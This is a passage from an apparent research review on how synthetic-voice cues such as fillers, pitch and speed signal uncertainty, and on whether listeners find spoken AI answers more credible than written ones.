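| Pause and rise | 2.02 | 1.8 |
| "Uh" and rise | 1.91 | 1.0 |
| All three | 1.59 | 0.1 |

Every combination sounded more certain than strict addition predicts, and the prediction for all three cues falls below the bottom of the scale. The scale is part of the reason, because a listener who has given an answer a 2 has little room to go lower. The results are additive only in the looser sense that more cues tend to make the voice sound less certain. Even this tendency is weak at the lower end, since answers with three cues were not reliably different from those with two. A designer who wants a voice to express several degrees of doubt would therefore gain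 little from a third cue.

Half of the 56 adults in Freiburg were autistic. The researchers had expected the autistic adults to perceive less doubt than the others when the cues were slight, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. Each person heard each version only once, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

*Synthesising Uncertainty* (Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson, 2017) tested different cues and similarly found that their effects are "not merely additive". The researchers built a voice entirely from spontaneous conversation and varied its vocal effort, which is roughly how hard a speaker pushes the voice. Listeners heard more uncertainty when the voice used less effort, contained filled pauses, or drew out function words (short grammatical words such as "the" or "of"). But the effect of a filled pause depended on whether the voice also drew out words,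 and the effect of drawing out words depended on vocal effort. Someone who wants to convey a specific level of doubt would therefore have to test the cues in combination as well as separately.

### Fillers compared with pitch and speed

*Where's the uh, hesitation?* (Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues, 2022) used whole sentences, which are closer to an assistant's speech than a robot saying "bananas". The researchers used a neural text-to-speech (TTS) system, which learns to speak from recordings. They trained it first on a large collection of read speech, then on 25 unscripted monologues by an Irish man talking about his hobbies and daily life. The resulting voice could say "uh" convincingly, and the researchers could set its average pitch and speed.

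The researchers generated eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version". They made three versions of each, with no filler, an "uh" at the start, or an "uh" in the middle ("the more uh, accurate version"). They combined these versions with three levels of pitch and three of speed, which gave 216 recordings. Listeners rated each recording by moving a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident", which the researchers converted into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers recruited 35 people online and analysed the ratings from 34 of them.

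Sentences sounded most confident without a filler and most hesitant with an "uh" in the middle. Lower pitch and faster speech also sounded more confident. Of all the combinations, fast, low speech with no filler sounded most confident, and slow, high speech with an "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. The F value for each feature compares the variation in ratings linked to that feature with the remaining noise. It was 598 for fillers, 99 for pitch and 52 for speed. F values show how clearly each effect stands out from the noise, so these figures don't mean that fillers matter six times as much as pitch. However, fillers also changed the ratings the most. Kirkland and colleagues suggest using fillers for large changes in apparent uncertainty, and pitch and speed for fine adjustments.

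This ranking partly reflects how much the researchers changed each feature. The fast sentences averaged 3.84 syllables a second and the slow ones 3.24, a difference of about 19%. The cloned voices that Porada and colleagues measured differed from the human recordings by more than that. Average pitch ranged from 107 to 147 hertz, or about five and a half semitones. A filler is either present or absent, with no middle setting. A larger change in speed might have had more effect, although too large a change would make the voice sound unnatural.

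The effects also depended on each other. Listeners rated low-pitched sentences as more confident than medium-pitched ones only when there was no filler, perhaps because a noticeable "uh" hides small differences in pitch. Speed also affected low-pitched sentences more when there was no filler. The researchers describe the three effects as generally additive, which is true only as a broad trend.

The result for pitch is hard to interpret. Kirkland and colleagues set the average pitch of a sentence and let the system choose the melody, so some sentences ended on a rise and others didn't. They acknowledge that the system may have raised the average partly by adding a rise at the end. Goupil and colleagues found that listeners responded to the ending, not the average, so Kirkland's listeners may have been reacting to the rise. Every sentence also began with "I think", which is itself a hedge,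 so an "uh" may have a different effect in a plain statement such as "It opens at ten."

Adjusting one feature of a neural TTS voice often changes others unintentionally. *Prosody-controllable spontaneous TTS with neural HMMs* (2022) describes a system in which the pitch setting also affects how creaky the voice sounds. This can be useful to a designer, because the features change together much as they do in a person. It is a drawback in an experiment, because listeners who hear doubt in the altered voice may be responding to the creak rather than the pitch. The Freiburg researchers therefore used an articulatory synthesiser, which isolates each cue, but its one-word answers are much less like the speech of a current assistant.

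### Cloned voices that sound sure or doubtful

Designers can also make a synthetic voice sound doubtful by cloning a person who is speaking doubtfully, without adjusting individual features. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used cloned Mandarin recordings made this way in *Inconsistent prosodies more severely impair speaker discrimination of Artificial-Intelligence-cloned than human talkers*. They selected pairs in which the confident version of a sentence sounded more confident than the doubtful one, so current cloning can reproduce the difference, at least in selected recordings.

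Chen and Jiang then compared how a confident tone affects human and cloned voices. Eight people each spoke ten statements about geography or trivia in both a confident and a doubtful tone, and Huawei's voice assistant produced a cloned version of each, making 320 recordings in all. Forty native Chinese speakers rated each recording on 16 seven-point scales, including how confident, humanlike, friendly and trustworthy the speaker sounded.

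Human voices did better than cloned voices on most of the scales. Both got higher social ratings when they sounded more confident, and for most of these ratings the increase was larger for the clones. When listeners rated a cloned voice one standard deviation more confident, they rated it 0.77 points more humanlike, compared with 0.28 points for a human voice. For friendliness, the increases were 0.56 points for clones and 0.21 for human voices. For trustworthiness, the scale most relevant to overtrust, the increases were large and nearly equal, at 1.05 points for clones and 0.97 for human voices.

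Chen and Jiang compared each listener's ratings with how confident that listener found the voice, not with whether the speaker had used a confident or doubtful tone, so these figures don't measure the effect of tone directly. A listener who likes a recording may rate it highly on everything, which would produce the same pattern even if the tone made no difference. They also found that human voices with a livelier delivery (faster, louder and more confident) were more appealing overall, but found no such link for clones. They suggest that listeners treat AI voices as outsiders, somewhat like people with a foreign accent. In *Prosodic cues strengthen human-AI voice boundaries*, 48 listeners likewise rated AI speech as less humanlike than human speech, whether the tone was confident or doubtful.

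The trustworthiness ratings are the closest these experiments come to measuring belief, but listeners were still judging the speaker. Nobody asked them whether the statements about geography were true. The students who heard the robot say "bananas" didn't have to decide whether the picture showed bananas, and the robot's uncertainty was fictional. Chen and Jiang warn that trustworthiness ratings may not predict how people behave.

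### What a machine's "uh" could mean

Listeners are likely to treat an "uh" as a sign of doubt when an experiment asks them how certain a voice sounds. In everyday use they could explain it in other ways, most obviously that the machine is still working on the answer. The Freiburg researchers acknowledge that their four-second pause could have sounded like processing time. Comments from students in an earlier study suggested that they thought the robot was unsure, but the researchers say the two interpretations are too closely related to separate. Listeners have to work out the reason for the delay, as they do with a human "uh" on Clark and Fox Tree's account.

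Some designers add hesitations to cover delays. In *Micro-Structure of Disfluencies*, Betz, Wagner and Schlangen worked on incremental dialogue systems, which respond quickly by starting to speak before the whole reply is ready. Sometimes the next part isn't ready in time, and the system can fill the gap with a drawn-out word or a pause, as people do in conversation. The hesitation then reflects how much of the reply is ready, which may have little to do with whether the reply is right.

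A speaker can also use a filler to show that they haven't finished. This didn't matter in the robot experiments, where nobody was waiting to interrupt, but users can interrupt many current assistants. *Interactive Hesitation Synthesis and Its Evaluation* (2017) describes a system that hesitates to manage the flow of the dialogue and the user's attention. Evaluations of such systems found that hesitations lower the perceived quality of the speech, whereas the "uh" in the 2013 robot experiment didn't make the voice less natural. The difference may come from the synthesiser or from how often the voice hesitates, and a single "uh" before a one-word answer is a weak test of whether hesitation makes a voice less natural.

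Other fillers serve only to make speech sound natural, like the "uhs" in Porada and colleagues' simulated meetings, which don't reflect anyone's doubt. *How to train your fillers* (Székely, Henter and colleagues, 2019) explains that a neural TTS system can insert fillers into fluent text by itself if it learns from spontaneous speech in which the "uhs" and "ums" are poorly labelled. Such a voice could say "Christmas is on, um, a Friday" even when the model's confidence in the answer is 98%.

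Each additional use makes the filler less informative about errors. Suppose again that 98 of 100 Christmas answers and 55 of 100 pharmacy answers are right. If the assistant says "uh" before every pharmacy answer and only then, 45% of the answers after an "uh" are wrong, compared with 2% of the others. If it also says "uh" before half of the Christmas answers to sound more human, the error rate after an "uh" falls to 31%. If it says "uh" at random, the error rate is 23.5% with or without the filler, so hearing doubt in it doesn't help a listener tell which answers are wrong.

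## Whether people believe spoken answers more than written ones

The experiments on synthetic voices mostly measured how sure a speaker sounded, which leaves open whether people believe what the voice tells them. Researchers have usually studied that question by comparing speech with print. A modality effect is a difference in how people judge or use the same words depending on whether they hear or read them. For example, people who hear "It opens at ten" might find it more believable than people who read it on a screen.

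Several experiments have found such effects, but they are small, and they appear on some measures and not on others.

### Why speech might be more believable

*Hearing or Reading*, a short article by Utz for the University of Tübingen, gives two explanations. One is that a human-like voice makes people feel they are dealing with an intelligent being. In conversation, people usually assume that what they hear is true and don't ask where it came from, and they may do the same with a machine. The idea comes from a 2008 model by the communication researcher Sundar, in which features of a medium trigger mental shortcuts, such as trusting a medium more the closer it seems to real life.

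The other explanation is that speech can't be reread. Utz describes an experiment in which people received information about appendicitis that began with the most common symptoms and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. A reader who senses a contradiction can look back at the previous sentence, but a listener has to remember it, and listeners noticed such problems less often. This explanation should matter most for long answers, since a short one like "It opens at ten" is easy to remember.

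The evidence that listening takes more effort than reading is also mixed. In research on teaching, spoken explanations have sometimes required less mental effort than written ones, and in a 2021 study people thought more about information from a voice assistant than about information from a text-based one.

Missing sources may also affect how much people believe spoken answers. A search engine shows a list of websites, while a smart speaker usually reads out one answer, often without naming a source. A 2021 audit of Amazon's Alexa found that most responses had no identifiable source, and *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?* reports similar problems with Alexa's answers about the news. This issue is separate from how a voice sounds, because both spoken and written answers can include or omit their sources.

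Speech may also make people feel better about whatever it describes. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023), in *Language modality influences risk perception*, ran three experiments with 984 people, who read or heard about the advantages and disadvantages of technologies. In the first, listeners rated unfamiliar technologies such as vaccine strips 7.58 out of 9 for benefit and 5.21 for risk, while readers gave them 7.19 and 5.57. The second experiment had a similar result, partly explained by listeners' warmer feelings about the technologies. In the third, whether people listened or read made no difference for familiar technologies such as nuclear energy, about which they presumably already had firm opinions.

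### The same answer from a smart speaker and a search engine

The most direct evidence about wrong answers comes from Gaiser and Utz's *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (2024), which reports an online experiment with 399 people in Germany. The researchers told participants that the answers would come from a new search engine or a new smart speaker, both called Yoursearch. One group read six answers as search results, with one result per question, and the other heard Alexa's voice read the same text.

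The questions covered health, general facts and what to do in certain situations. In each category, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information. For example, the advice on stopping a nosebleed was correct, but the advice on meeting a wolf was something like feeding it. Each answer named a reputable source (such as a public authority), a less reputable one (such as a lifestyle magazine), or none. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer, and the average of the three ratings was the answer's credibility score.

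Listeners rated the answers 5.66 on average, and readers rated them 5.44. The gap was about a quarter of the typical spread between participants (d = 0.26). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would give a higher average than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if format made no difference. In a second experiment with 398 people, listeners averaged 5.75 and readers 5.54 (d = 0.25).

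If speech made answers more believable in general, people wouldn't necessarily get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It matters more whether listeners rated false answers lower than true ones by as much as readers did.

| Experiment | Modality | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Text | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| First | Speech | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
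| Second | Text | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Second | Speech | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

In both experiments the drop was larger for readers than for listeners (interaction between accuracy and modality, p < 0.01 and p < 0.05), so listeners were worse than readers at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The figures from the first experiment probably exaggerate the interaction. Half the answers were accurate, so if readers and listeners had both rated those 5.79 on average, their overall averages would have been about 5.48 and 5.64, not 5.44 and 5.66. The paper's statistical model estimates the ratings of accurate answers at 5.73 for readers and 5.85 for listeners. The midpoint is 5.79, so that figure looks like an average over both groups. With the model's estimates, ratings fall by 0.57 for readers and about 0.36 for listeners when answers are inaccurate, which is much closer to the drops in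 the second experiment. On this basis, speech added about 0.1 points to the ratings of accurate answers and 0.32 to those of inaccurate ones in both experiments.

People rated false information a third of a point more credible on a 7-point scale when an assistant read it out, a smaller difference than Utz's article suggests with the phrase "far more credible". Those who read the false answers themselves still rated them above 5, well above the middle of the scale, so most of the misplaced belief was there without any voice.

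### Missing sources, and what failed to replicate

In the first experiment, listeners rated answers with no source about as highly as answers from reputable sources (5.79 and 5.80), while readers rated them nearly as low as answers from less reputable sources (5.37 and 5.30). Readers rated answers from reputable sources 5.65, and listeners rated answers from less reputable ones 5.40.

The second experiment confirmed only half of this. Listeners again rated answers without a source about as credible as those from reputable sources (5.91 and 5.81), but this time readers did too (5.58 and 5.60). The difference between listeners and readers in how much the source mattered was no longer significant (p = 0.17), although a table in the paper still lists a reliable estimate for the missing source. The safest conclusion is that listeners don't find an answer less credible when it has no source, but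 it is unclear whether readers do.

Two other results did not replicate. In the first experiment, participants rated the smart speaker itself as more credible than the search engine (5.21 and 4.89), but in the second the gap was smaller and not quite significant (5.02 and 4.84, p = 0.06). The difference between the groups over missing sources was greatest among people who cared little about the topic in the first experiment, but not in the second (p = 0.69).

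The experiments are a limited guide to real use. Participants played recordings instead of asking the questions themselves, and they had nothing else to do while listening. Gaiser and Utz suggest that people who are cooking or driving may be even less critical. Some participants probably knew Alexa's voice and had opinions about it. The two groups also believed they were using different products, a smart speaker and a search engine, so some of the effect could come from what people think of those products rather than from hearing or reading the answers.

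Gaiser has since written her doctoral thesis on the subject at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, and defended it in March 2026. According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), she found that people like the convenience of smart speakers but rarely question their answers. She thinks interactive functions for checking an answer are promising, but they help only people who use them "instead of simply accepting the initial spoken answer".

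### Adding a voice to text

Many assistants show their answer on a screen while they speak it. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement with 2,165 adults in the United States. Participants clicked to ask 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and an imitation LLM gave prewritten answers. Everyone saw the answers as text, and half the participants also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

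People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more human-like. The increase in rated accuracy was smaller when the topic was medication or careers. The voice didn't change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on an answer that turned out to be wrong, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. Making an answer seem more accurate may have little effect on reliance if people remain just as willing to check it. However, nobody observed whether participants actually checked the answers.

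In this experiment, listeners could reread the text on the screen, and both groups had the same information about sources. The fleeting nature of speech and missing sources therefore can't explain the difference in accuracy ratings, which makes human-likeness a more plausible cause. Participants who found the system more human-like also found it more trustworthy, but this is only a correlation, and the voice made the system seem more human-like without making it seem more trustworthy.

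Cohn and colleagues didn't vary whether the answers were right, so their results can't show that a voice makes people believe errors. When an answer is correct, rating it as more accurate may even be an improvement. They recommend using a voice only when the model's confidence is high, or adding audible signs of uncertainty where that isn't possible, but they didn't test an uncertain voice.

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, re-analysed data from 1,485 of the same participants, so it isn't an independent replication. Adults aged 18 to 26, the youngest group, gave lower accuracy ratings than average, but the voice raised accuracy ratings equally in every age group. The reported odds ratio was 1.12 (1 would mean no effect), which compares speech with the average of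 both conditions. Relative to text alone, it would be about 1.25, which is still small.

The researchers also asked participants whether the system seemed like a real person, and analysed 400 of the replies. Those who had heard the voice were more likely to mention whether the system seemed robotic. One said it spoke "with no tones to its voice", while another said it sounded real. A voice evidently gives people more to judge, and some think less of the system because of it.

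### Riskier decisions without more trust

*Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) measured decisions as well as attitudes. On each of 12 evenings, participants used a forecast of the lowest temperature to decide whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $3,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore the better choice on average when the probability of freezing was above one third. Participants earned a small bonus for the money they had left, but didn't learn the outcome of each decision.

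Some participants saw the forecast as a graph. Others saw the graph without its temperature scale and either read a paragraph or heard a recording of it in one of six synthetic voices. The researchers analysed answers from 218 people. They called a decision risky if someone left the roads unsalted when freezing was likely enough to justify the cost of salting, and conservative if someone salted them unnecessarily.

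Listeners made more risky decisions and more conservative ones than would be expected if the form of the forecast made no difference. Readers of the text made more rational decisions. This looks more like difficulty using the forecast than excessive faith in it, which would not obviously produce errors in both directions. The recording lasted about 30 seconds and contained several temperatures. Participants could replay it but usually played it only once, and just 12 people mentioned writing the numbers down. The result fits the explanation that speech can't be reread.

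Listeners were more confident in their decisions than readers, averaging 85.5 compared with 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100, but they didn't trust the forecast reliably more. The researchers measured trust by averaging ratings for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. Speech scored 6.7 out of 10, text 6.3 and the graph alone 6.1. In an earlier experiment by the same team, without the added graph, participants trusted speech more. The researchers suspect that the graph made the difference, since some participants found it confusing without its scale.

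So the people who made the worst decisions were at least as sure of them as anyone else was of theirs, and a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem. But these errors differ from believing a wrong answer, because the forecasts were not false and their uncertainty was explicit, in phrases such as "there is a 50% chance".

Stokes and colleagues also predicted that men's voices, lower voices and faster voices would seem more reliable, and so lead to better decisions and more trust. None had a clear effect on either. Contrary to the prediction, listeners were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the voice was higher, by about two points for each standard deviation of pitch. Because the study used only six voices, something other than pitch could easily have caused this. The researchers note that the voices also differed in how they pronounced the letter "t",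 and that the lower ones may have sounded creaky.

### Null and contrary results

Earlier comparisons of speech and text have produced mixed results. Gaiser and Utz cite studies in which people gave television news more credibility than newspapers, and others in which they preferred online news as text. In a 2021 study of messaging apps, people found false stories more credible as video than as text or audio, but credibility did not differ reliably between text and audio.

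*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 recent studies and reports that people trusted text interfaces more than voice or embodied ones, especially in healthcare. This finding rests on only two papers by one team. Of the 33 studies, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, not by observing their behaviour.

A conversational format may increase credibility even without sound. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* used only written material. People found false health information more credible in a conversation with an LLM than in an article, and a discussion forum had a similar effect. Comparing a talking assistant with a web page may therefore measure the effect of conversation as well as that of the voice.

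### Voice assistants built on language models

The experiments by Gaiser and Utz, Cohn and colleagues, and Stokes and colleagues all used recordings. People now hold long conversations with assistants that respond to what they say, but recent research on these conversations doesn't settle whether speech is more believable than text.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an LLM about the merits of feminism. The LLM argued for feminism, argued against it, or stayed neutral. It moved opinions towards whichever side it took, and more strongly when it argued in favour. Spoken conversation with an LLM can therefore change minds, but every participant used speech, so a written conversation might have been just as persuasive.

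*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) covers both typed and spoken conversations. In both, an LLM changed people's views more than a control conversation did. However, the spoken group had only 24 people, who could see a transcript as they talked. The researchers compared each group with the control conversations but did not compare the typed and spoken groups with each other.

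There is better evidence that spoken answers can be wrong more often. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) tested voice systems and text models on the same 2,931 problems. A voice system that used GPT-5 for its reasoning scored 24.7 percentage points lower than GPT-5 did in text, and Google's Gemini scored 39.7 points lower by voice. Those systems are more than a year old, and the gap may have narrowed. As long as the gap remains, even a small tendency to be less critical of speech matters more, because listeners have more errors to catch.

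### Why the voice's confidence may not be the cause

None of these comparisons can show that people believe spoken answers because the voice sounds sure. Moving an answer from the screen to a loudspeaker adds prosody, but it also adds a seemingly human speaker and removes the chance to reread. In Gaiser and Utz's experiments, it also changed which product the answer supposedly came from. Gaiser and Utz didn't vary how certain Alexa sounded or ask listeners how certain they found it.

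The voices in the other experiments weren't designed to sound confident either. Stokes and colleagues slowed the voices to 70% of normal speed for numbers and 65% for words such as "might", and lowered the pitch slightly on both, to convey that the forecast was uncertain. Geipel and colleagues asked human speakers to read neutrally. People can hear neutral speech as a sign of certainty, so perceived confidence may still have had an effect, but these experiments don't show that it did.

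Accent and sound quality could also distort a comparison between speech and text. In a small follow-up with 90 people, Stokes and colleagues found lower trust in forecasts from two Indian voices and a Kenyan woman's voice than in those from British and American voices. Trust was not lower for a Kenyan man's voice, which was the fastest. They treated this as exploratory and didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance. Gersema (2018), in *The quality of audio influences whether you believe what you hear*, reports two experiments on sound quality by the psychologists Newman and Schwarz, with 97 and 99 participants. When they degraded the sound of scientists' talks and interviews, people thought less of the scientists and their research. Schwarz's explanation is that people find information less credible when it is hard to process. Listeners might therefore trust a clear studio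 recording more than text, but not the same recording played through a crackling loudspeaker.

Only a comparison between voices can isolate the effect of sounding confident. Suppose that people rate a false answer 5.2 in text and 5.5 in an assistant's usual voice. If they also rate it 5.5 in a hesitant voice, the difference comes from using any voice at all, and sounding less sure would not help. If they rate it 4.8 in the hesitant voice, prosody matters a great deal. The results of Gaiser and Utz are compatible with both possibilities. A study that finds no difference between speech and text doesn't rule out an effect of confident prosody either, because a confident voice could raise belief while an unpleasant accent or poor sound lowers it by the same amount. *Voice and Choice* did compare voices, and found that altering a synthetic voice to sound more expert and confident made listeners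 no more likely to say they would ask about cancer screening.

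## Whether a confident voice makes people accept wrong answers

The argument that a confident voice leads people to accept wrong answers has four premises:

1. Listeners use prosody to judge how sure a speaker is.
2. A synthetic voice sounds sure whether or not its answer is right.
3. People are more inclined to believe a speaker who sounds sure.
4. They don't correct for this when the answer is wrong.

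If all four hold, people will accept some wrong answers that they would have doubted in a less confident voice.

Experiments with human and synthetic voices suggest that listeners hear confidence in prosody. People also seem to infer a machine's confidence from its speed. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes research in which participants watched humans or AI systems make decisions and estimated how confident each one was. Participants gave higher estimates when the response was quick, even when this was unjustified.

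It is less clear that synthetic voices sound confident, since listeners found cloned Mandarin voices less confident than the human originals. But the argument holds even if the voice sounds only moderately confident, as long as it sounds no more doubtful when the answer is wrong. A TTS system that receives only the finished text should meet that condition. The argument therefore depends mainly on how a confident voice affects belief and whether listeners can resist that effect.

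### How much a confident voice persuades

In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) asked speakers to read the same text aloud twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade a listener. The speakers could change only their voice. More than 4,200 listeners each heard one recording.

In the first two experiments, listeners heard a positive review of a television and rated how much they would like to buy it and how satisfied they would be with it. In the third, speakers praised a short task that listeners might have to do. The persuasive voice raised ratings by 0.16, 0.20 and 0.35 points on a 7-point scale (d = 0.15, 0.18 and 0.28). These effects are small, and the largest is about the size of the difference in credibility that Gaiser and Utz found between speech and text.

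In the last experiment, listeners chose whether to spend the rest of the study on the task that the speaker had praised or on a similar one. After hearing the persuasive voice, 81% chose the praised task, compared with 76% after the normal one. The researchers used only two speakers, whom they picked because their loudness changed by a typical amount between the two readings and little else did, which made an effect easier to detect.

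Listeners also thought the persuasive voice sounded more confident in every experiment (d = 0.19 to 0.49), and those who thought it sounded more confident had more favourable attitudes. Van Zant and Berger conclude that the voice persuaded people by sounding confident. This is plausible, but listeners rated the product and the speaker in the same session, so some may have thought the speaker sounded more confident because they already liked the product.

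Van Zant and Berger's explanation is also hard to extend to factual answers. They argue that a confident voice persuades because it suggests that the speaker endorses their own recommendation more strongly. A reviewer's enthusiasm is relevant to whether a television is worth buying, but not to when a pharmacy opens. For a factual answer like that, the voice would have to persuade by making the speaker seem well informed.

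Peng, Wang and Jiang (2025), in *On How Vocal Cues Impact Dynamic Credibility Judgments*, studied something closer to this question. They varied how confident a speaker sounded by morphing, in which software blends recordings to create intermediate voices. The researchers tracked mouse movements while 52 participants judged the speaker's credibility. A cursor that moves straight to one response suggests an easy decision, while a curved path suggests that the person was also drawn to another response.

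When participants perceived more confidence in a voice, they judged the speaker more credible, responded faster and moved the mouse more directly. Whether the voice sounded male or female had no significant effect on credibility. Peng and colleagues chose statements with neutral content, so participants had little besides the voice to judge by. People with some knowledge of the subject might be less influenced by the voice, and someone can find a speaker credible without accepting a particular answer.

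### When confidence works as a shortcut

Several psychologists have studied vocal confidence using the elaboration likelihood model. In this theory of persuasion, the same feature of a message can have different effects depending on how carefully people think about the content (their "elaboration"). Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021) review the evidence in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*.

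Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston reported the main experiments in *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (2018). In the first, 394 people heard a persuasive message spoken quickly or slowly, with falling or rising intonation. In two more, with 412 and 397 people, the researchers raised or lowered the pitch of the whole voice. As they predicted, speed, intonation and pitch all affected how confident the speaker sounded. Lower-pitched voices sounded more confident and were more persuasive.

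The researchers also varied how much people thought about the message. In the pitch experiment that the review describes in detail, they had some participants remember an eight-digit number while listening and told them that their answers would probably go unread. They let the others listen without distractions and made them feel personally responsible for their judgement.

Distracted listeners used a confident voice as a shortcut. They seem to have assumed, roughly, that a speaker who sounds sure must be right, and their attitudes became more favourable although their thoughts about the message did not. The voice also influenced attentive listeners, but by biasing their thinking. They had more favourable thoughts about the same arguments and based their attitudes on those thoughts.

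However, attentive listeners can sometimes disregard a confident voice. Guyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Vaughan-Johnston and others in which participants heard about a course in either public speaking or photography. A low, fast voice sounded more confident than a high, slow one in both cases. It improved attitudes towards the public-speaking course, where the speaker's delivery was evidence of what the course could achieve, but made no difference for the photography course. The result was the same with Spanish speakers. These findings may differ from those of the earlier studies because some messages leave more room for interpretation than others, and the theory predicts more bias when they do.

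People are more likely to use a confident voice as a shortcut for judging a short answer such as "It opens at ten," which leaves almost nothing to interpret and contains no arguments to weigh. This is especially likely if they are driving or cooking. A long explanation of a medical symptom gives the voice more opportunity to bias how people weigh the details. These are predictions from the theory, because the experiments used persuasive messages about products and policies.

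The theory also predicts that beliefs formed through a shortcut fade sooner and are easier to change than beliefs formed by careful thought. If so, a wrong opening time that someone accepted while distracted should be fairly easy to correct. Guyer and colleagues knew of no study, at the time of their review, that had tested this prediction for confident and unconfident speakers.

### When a confident voice backfires

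When people are neither distracted nor already listening closely, a confident voice may make them think more about what they hear, because a speaker who sounds sure may seem worth the effort. The extra thought should make good arguments more persuasive and the flaws in bad ones easier to notice.

*Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments that digitally lowered or raised the pitch of the last word in some sentences of a recorded message. The first experiment changed only 4.4% of the words, but listeners rated the speaker's confidence 5.55 out of 7 when the pitch fell and 4.82 when it rose.

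The message supported either a tax on junk food or a plan for students to work for their university in return for help with tuition. Some participants heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones. One weak argument was that the tax would pay for programmes for only a few people. The table shows how much more favourable attitudes were, on a 7-point scale, when sentences ended with falling instead of rising pitch.

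| Participants | Share of sentences altered | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 students in Spain | About half | +0.38 | −0.24 |
| 321 students in Canada | About half | +0.38 | −0.47 |
| 447 online workers in Britain | Three quarters | +0.40 | −0.36 |
| (same group) | One quarter | +0.19 | +0.47 |

When the researchers altered half or more of the sentences, the confident endings tended to help strong arguments and hurt weak ones. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant each time, but each effect on its own was reliable only in Canada. A larger share of the Canadian students' thoughts were also relevant after they heard the falling pitch (75.8% against 66.5%), which supports the idea that they thought harder about the message.

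In the last row, with a quarter of the sentences altered, the confident voice seemed to have the opposite effect and make weak arguments more persuasive, although this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). An unpublished experiment by the same team did not clearly show the expected pattern, but the pattern remained significant when the researchers combined all their data. *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion*, a doctoral thesis (Guyer, 2016), reports an earlier test of intonation that found no evidence for this mechanism, though the changes in intonation were only partly successful.

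The experiments also had no unaltered voice for comparison. In Britain, the voice with falling pitch sounded about equally confident whether the researchers altered a quarter of the sentences or three quarters (5.50 and 5.43), but the voice with rising pitch sounded less confident with more alterations (4.84 and 4.30). The gap therefore grew because the rising voice sounded more doubtful. Comparing only confident and doubtful speech can't show whether an assistant's usual voice increases belief or a doubtful voice reduces it.

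Guyer and colleagues cite research by Moore and others in which very fast speech made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, probably because listeners had too little time to assess them. Fast speech can therefore help a weak argument for reasons that have little to do with how confident the speaker sounds.

A listener who thinks carefully can notice that an argument is weak, but can't tell by thinking alone that an AI has given the wrong opening time for a pharmacy. Closer attention should help people find errors mainly in longer answers that contradict themselves, or in answers on subjects they know something about.

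### Which features of the voice matter

Results differ on which vocal features persuade people. In the first three experiments by Van Zant and Berger, speakers who were trying to persuade spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch, and varied their loudness more. Only loudness and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. Average pitch, speed and final intonation did not, although digitally changing them affected persuasion in the experiments by Guyer and his colleagues.

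The size of the changes may be part of the explanation. People trying to persuade alter their speaking speed only slightly, while researchers can alter it as much as they like. Van Zant and Berger also measured intonation over just the last 30 milliseconds of each recording, so they would have missed most sentence endings. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues altered the endings of many sentences and found effects only when the alterations were frequent.

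The results for loudness are hard to apply to a voice assistant. In a follow-up with 44 new speakers, the persuasive voice was only about one decibel louder than the normal one. Users set an assistant's volume and may hear it in a noisy kitchen, so a difference that small could easily be lost. Variation in loudness within a sentence would remain when the user changes the volume, and designers can control it.

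### Whether listeners correct for the voice

A confident voice does less harm if people discount it when they have reason to. Van Zant and Berger gave some listeners such a reason. In the first experiment, half the listeners read that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. In the second, some speakers began by saying they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television.

Both warnings made people like the television less, by 0.18 and 0.38 points, but neither reliably reduced the effect of the persuasive voice. In the third experiment, listeners noticed that speakers with a persuasive voice were trying to influence them, but the voice still had an effect. These results suggest that a general warning, such as a notice that an assistant makes mistakes, could lower trust in the assistant without weakening the influence of its voice. The evidence is not strong, however, because the voice's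 effect was so small that even these large experiments could have missed a reduction in it.

People may find it harder to hold a speaker responsible for a tone of voice than for words. According to Van Zant and Berger, earlier studies, including some by Tenney and colleagues, found that people discount confident claims from a clearly biased source, but that confident nonverbal behaviour continues to influence them even when they know about the bias. Tenney and colleagues think people give a speaker who shows confidence nonverbally the benefit of the doubt, because it is hard to say when a posture or a tone is too confident. A listener can later quote back "I'm certain it opens at ten", but a speaker who says only "It opens at ten" in a firm voice hasn't explicitly claimed to be certain.

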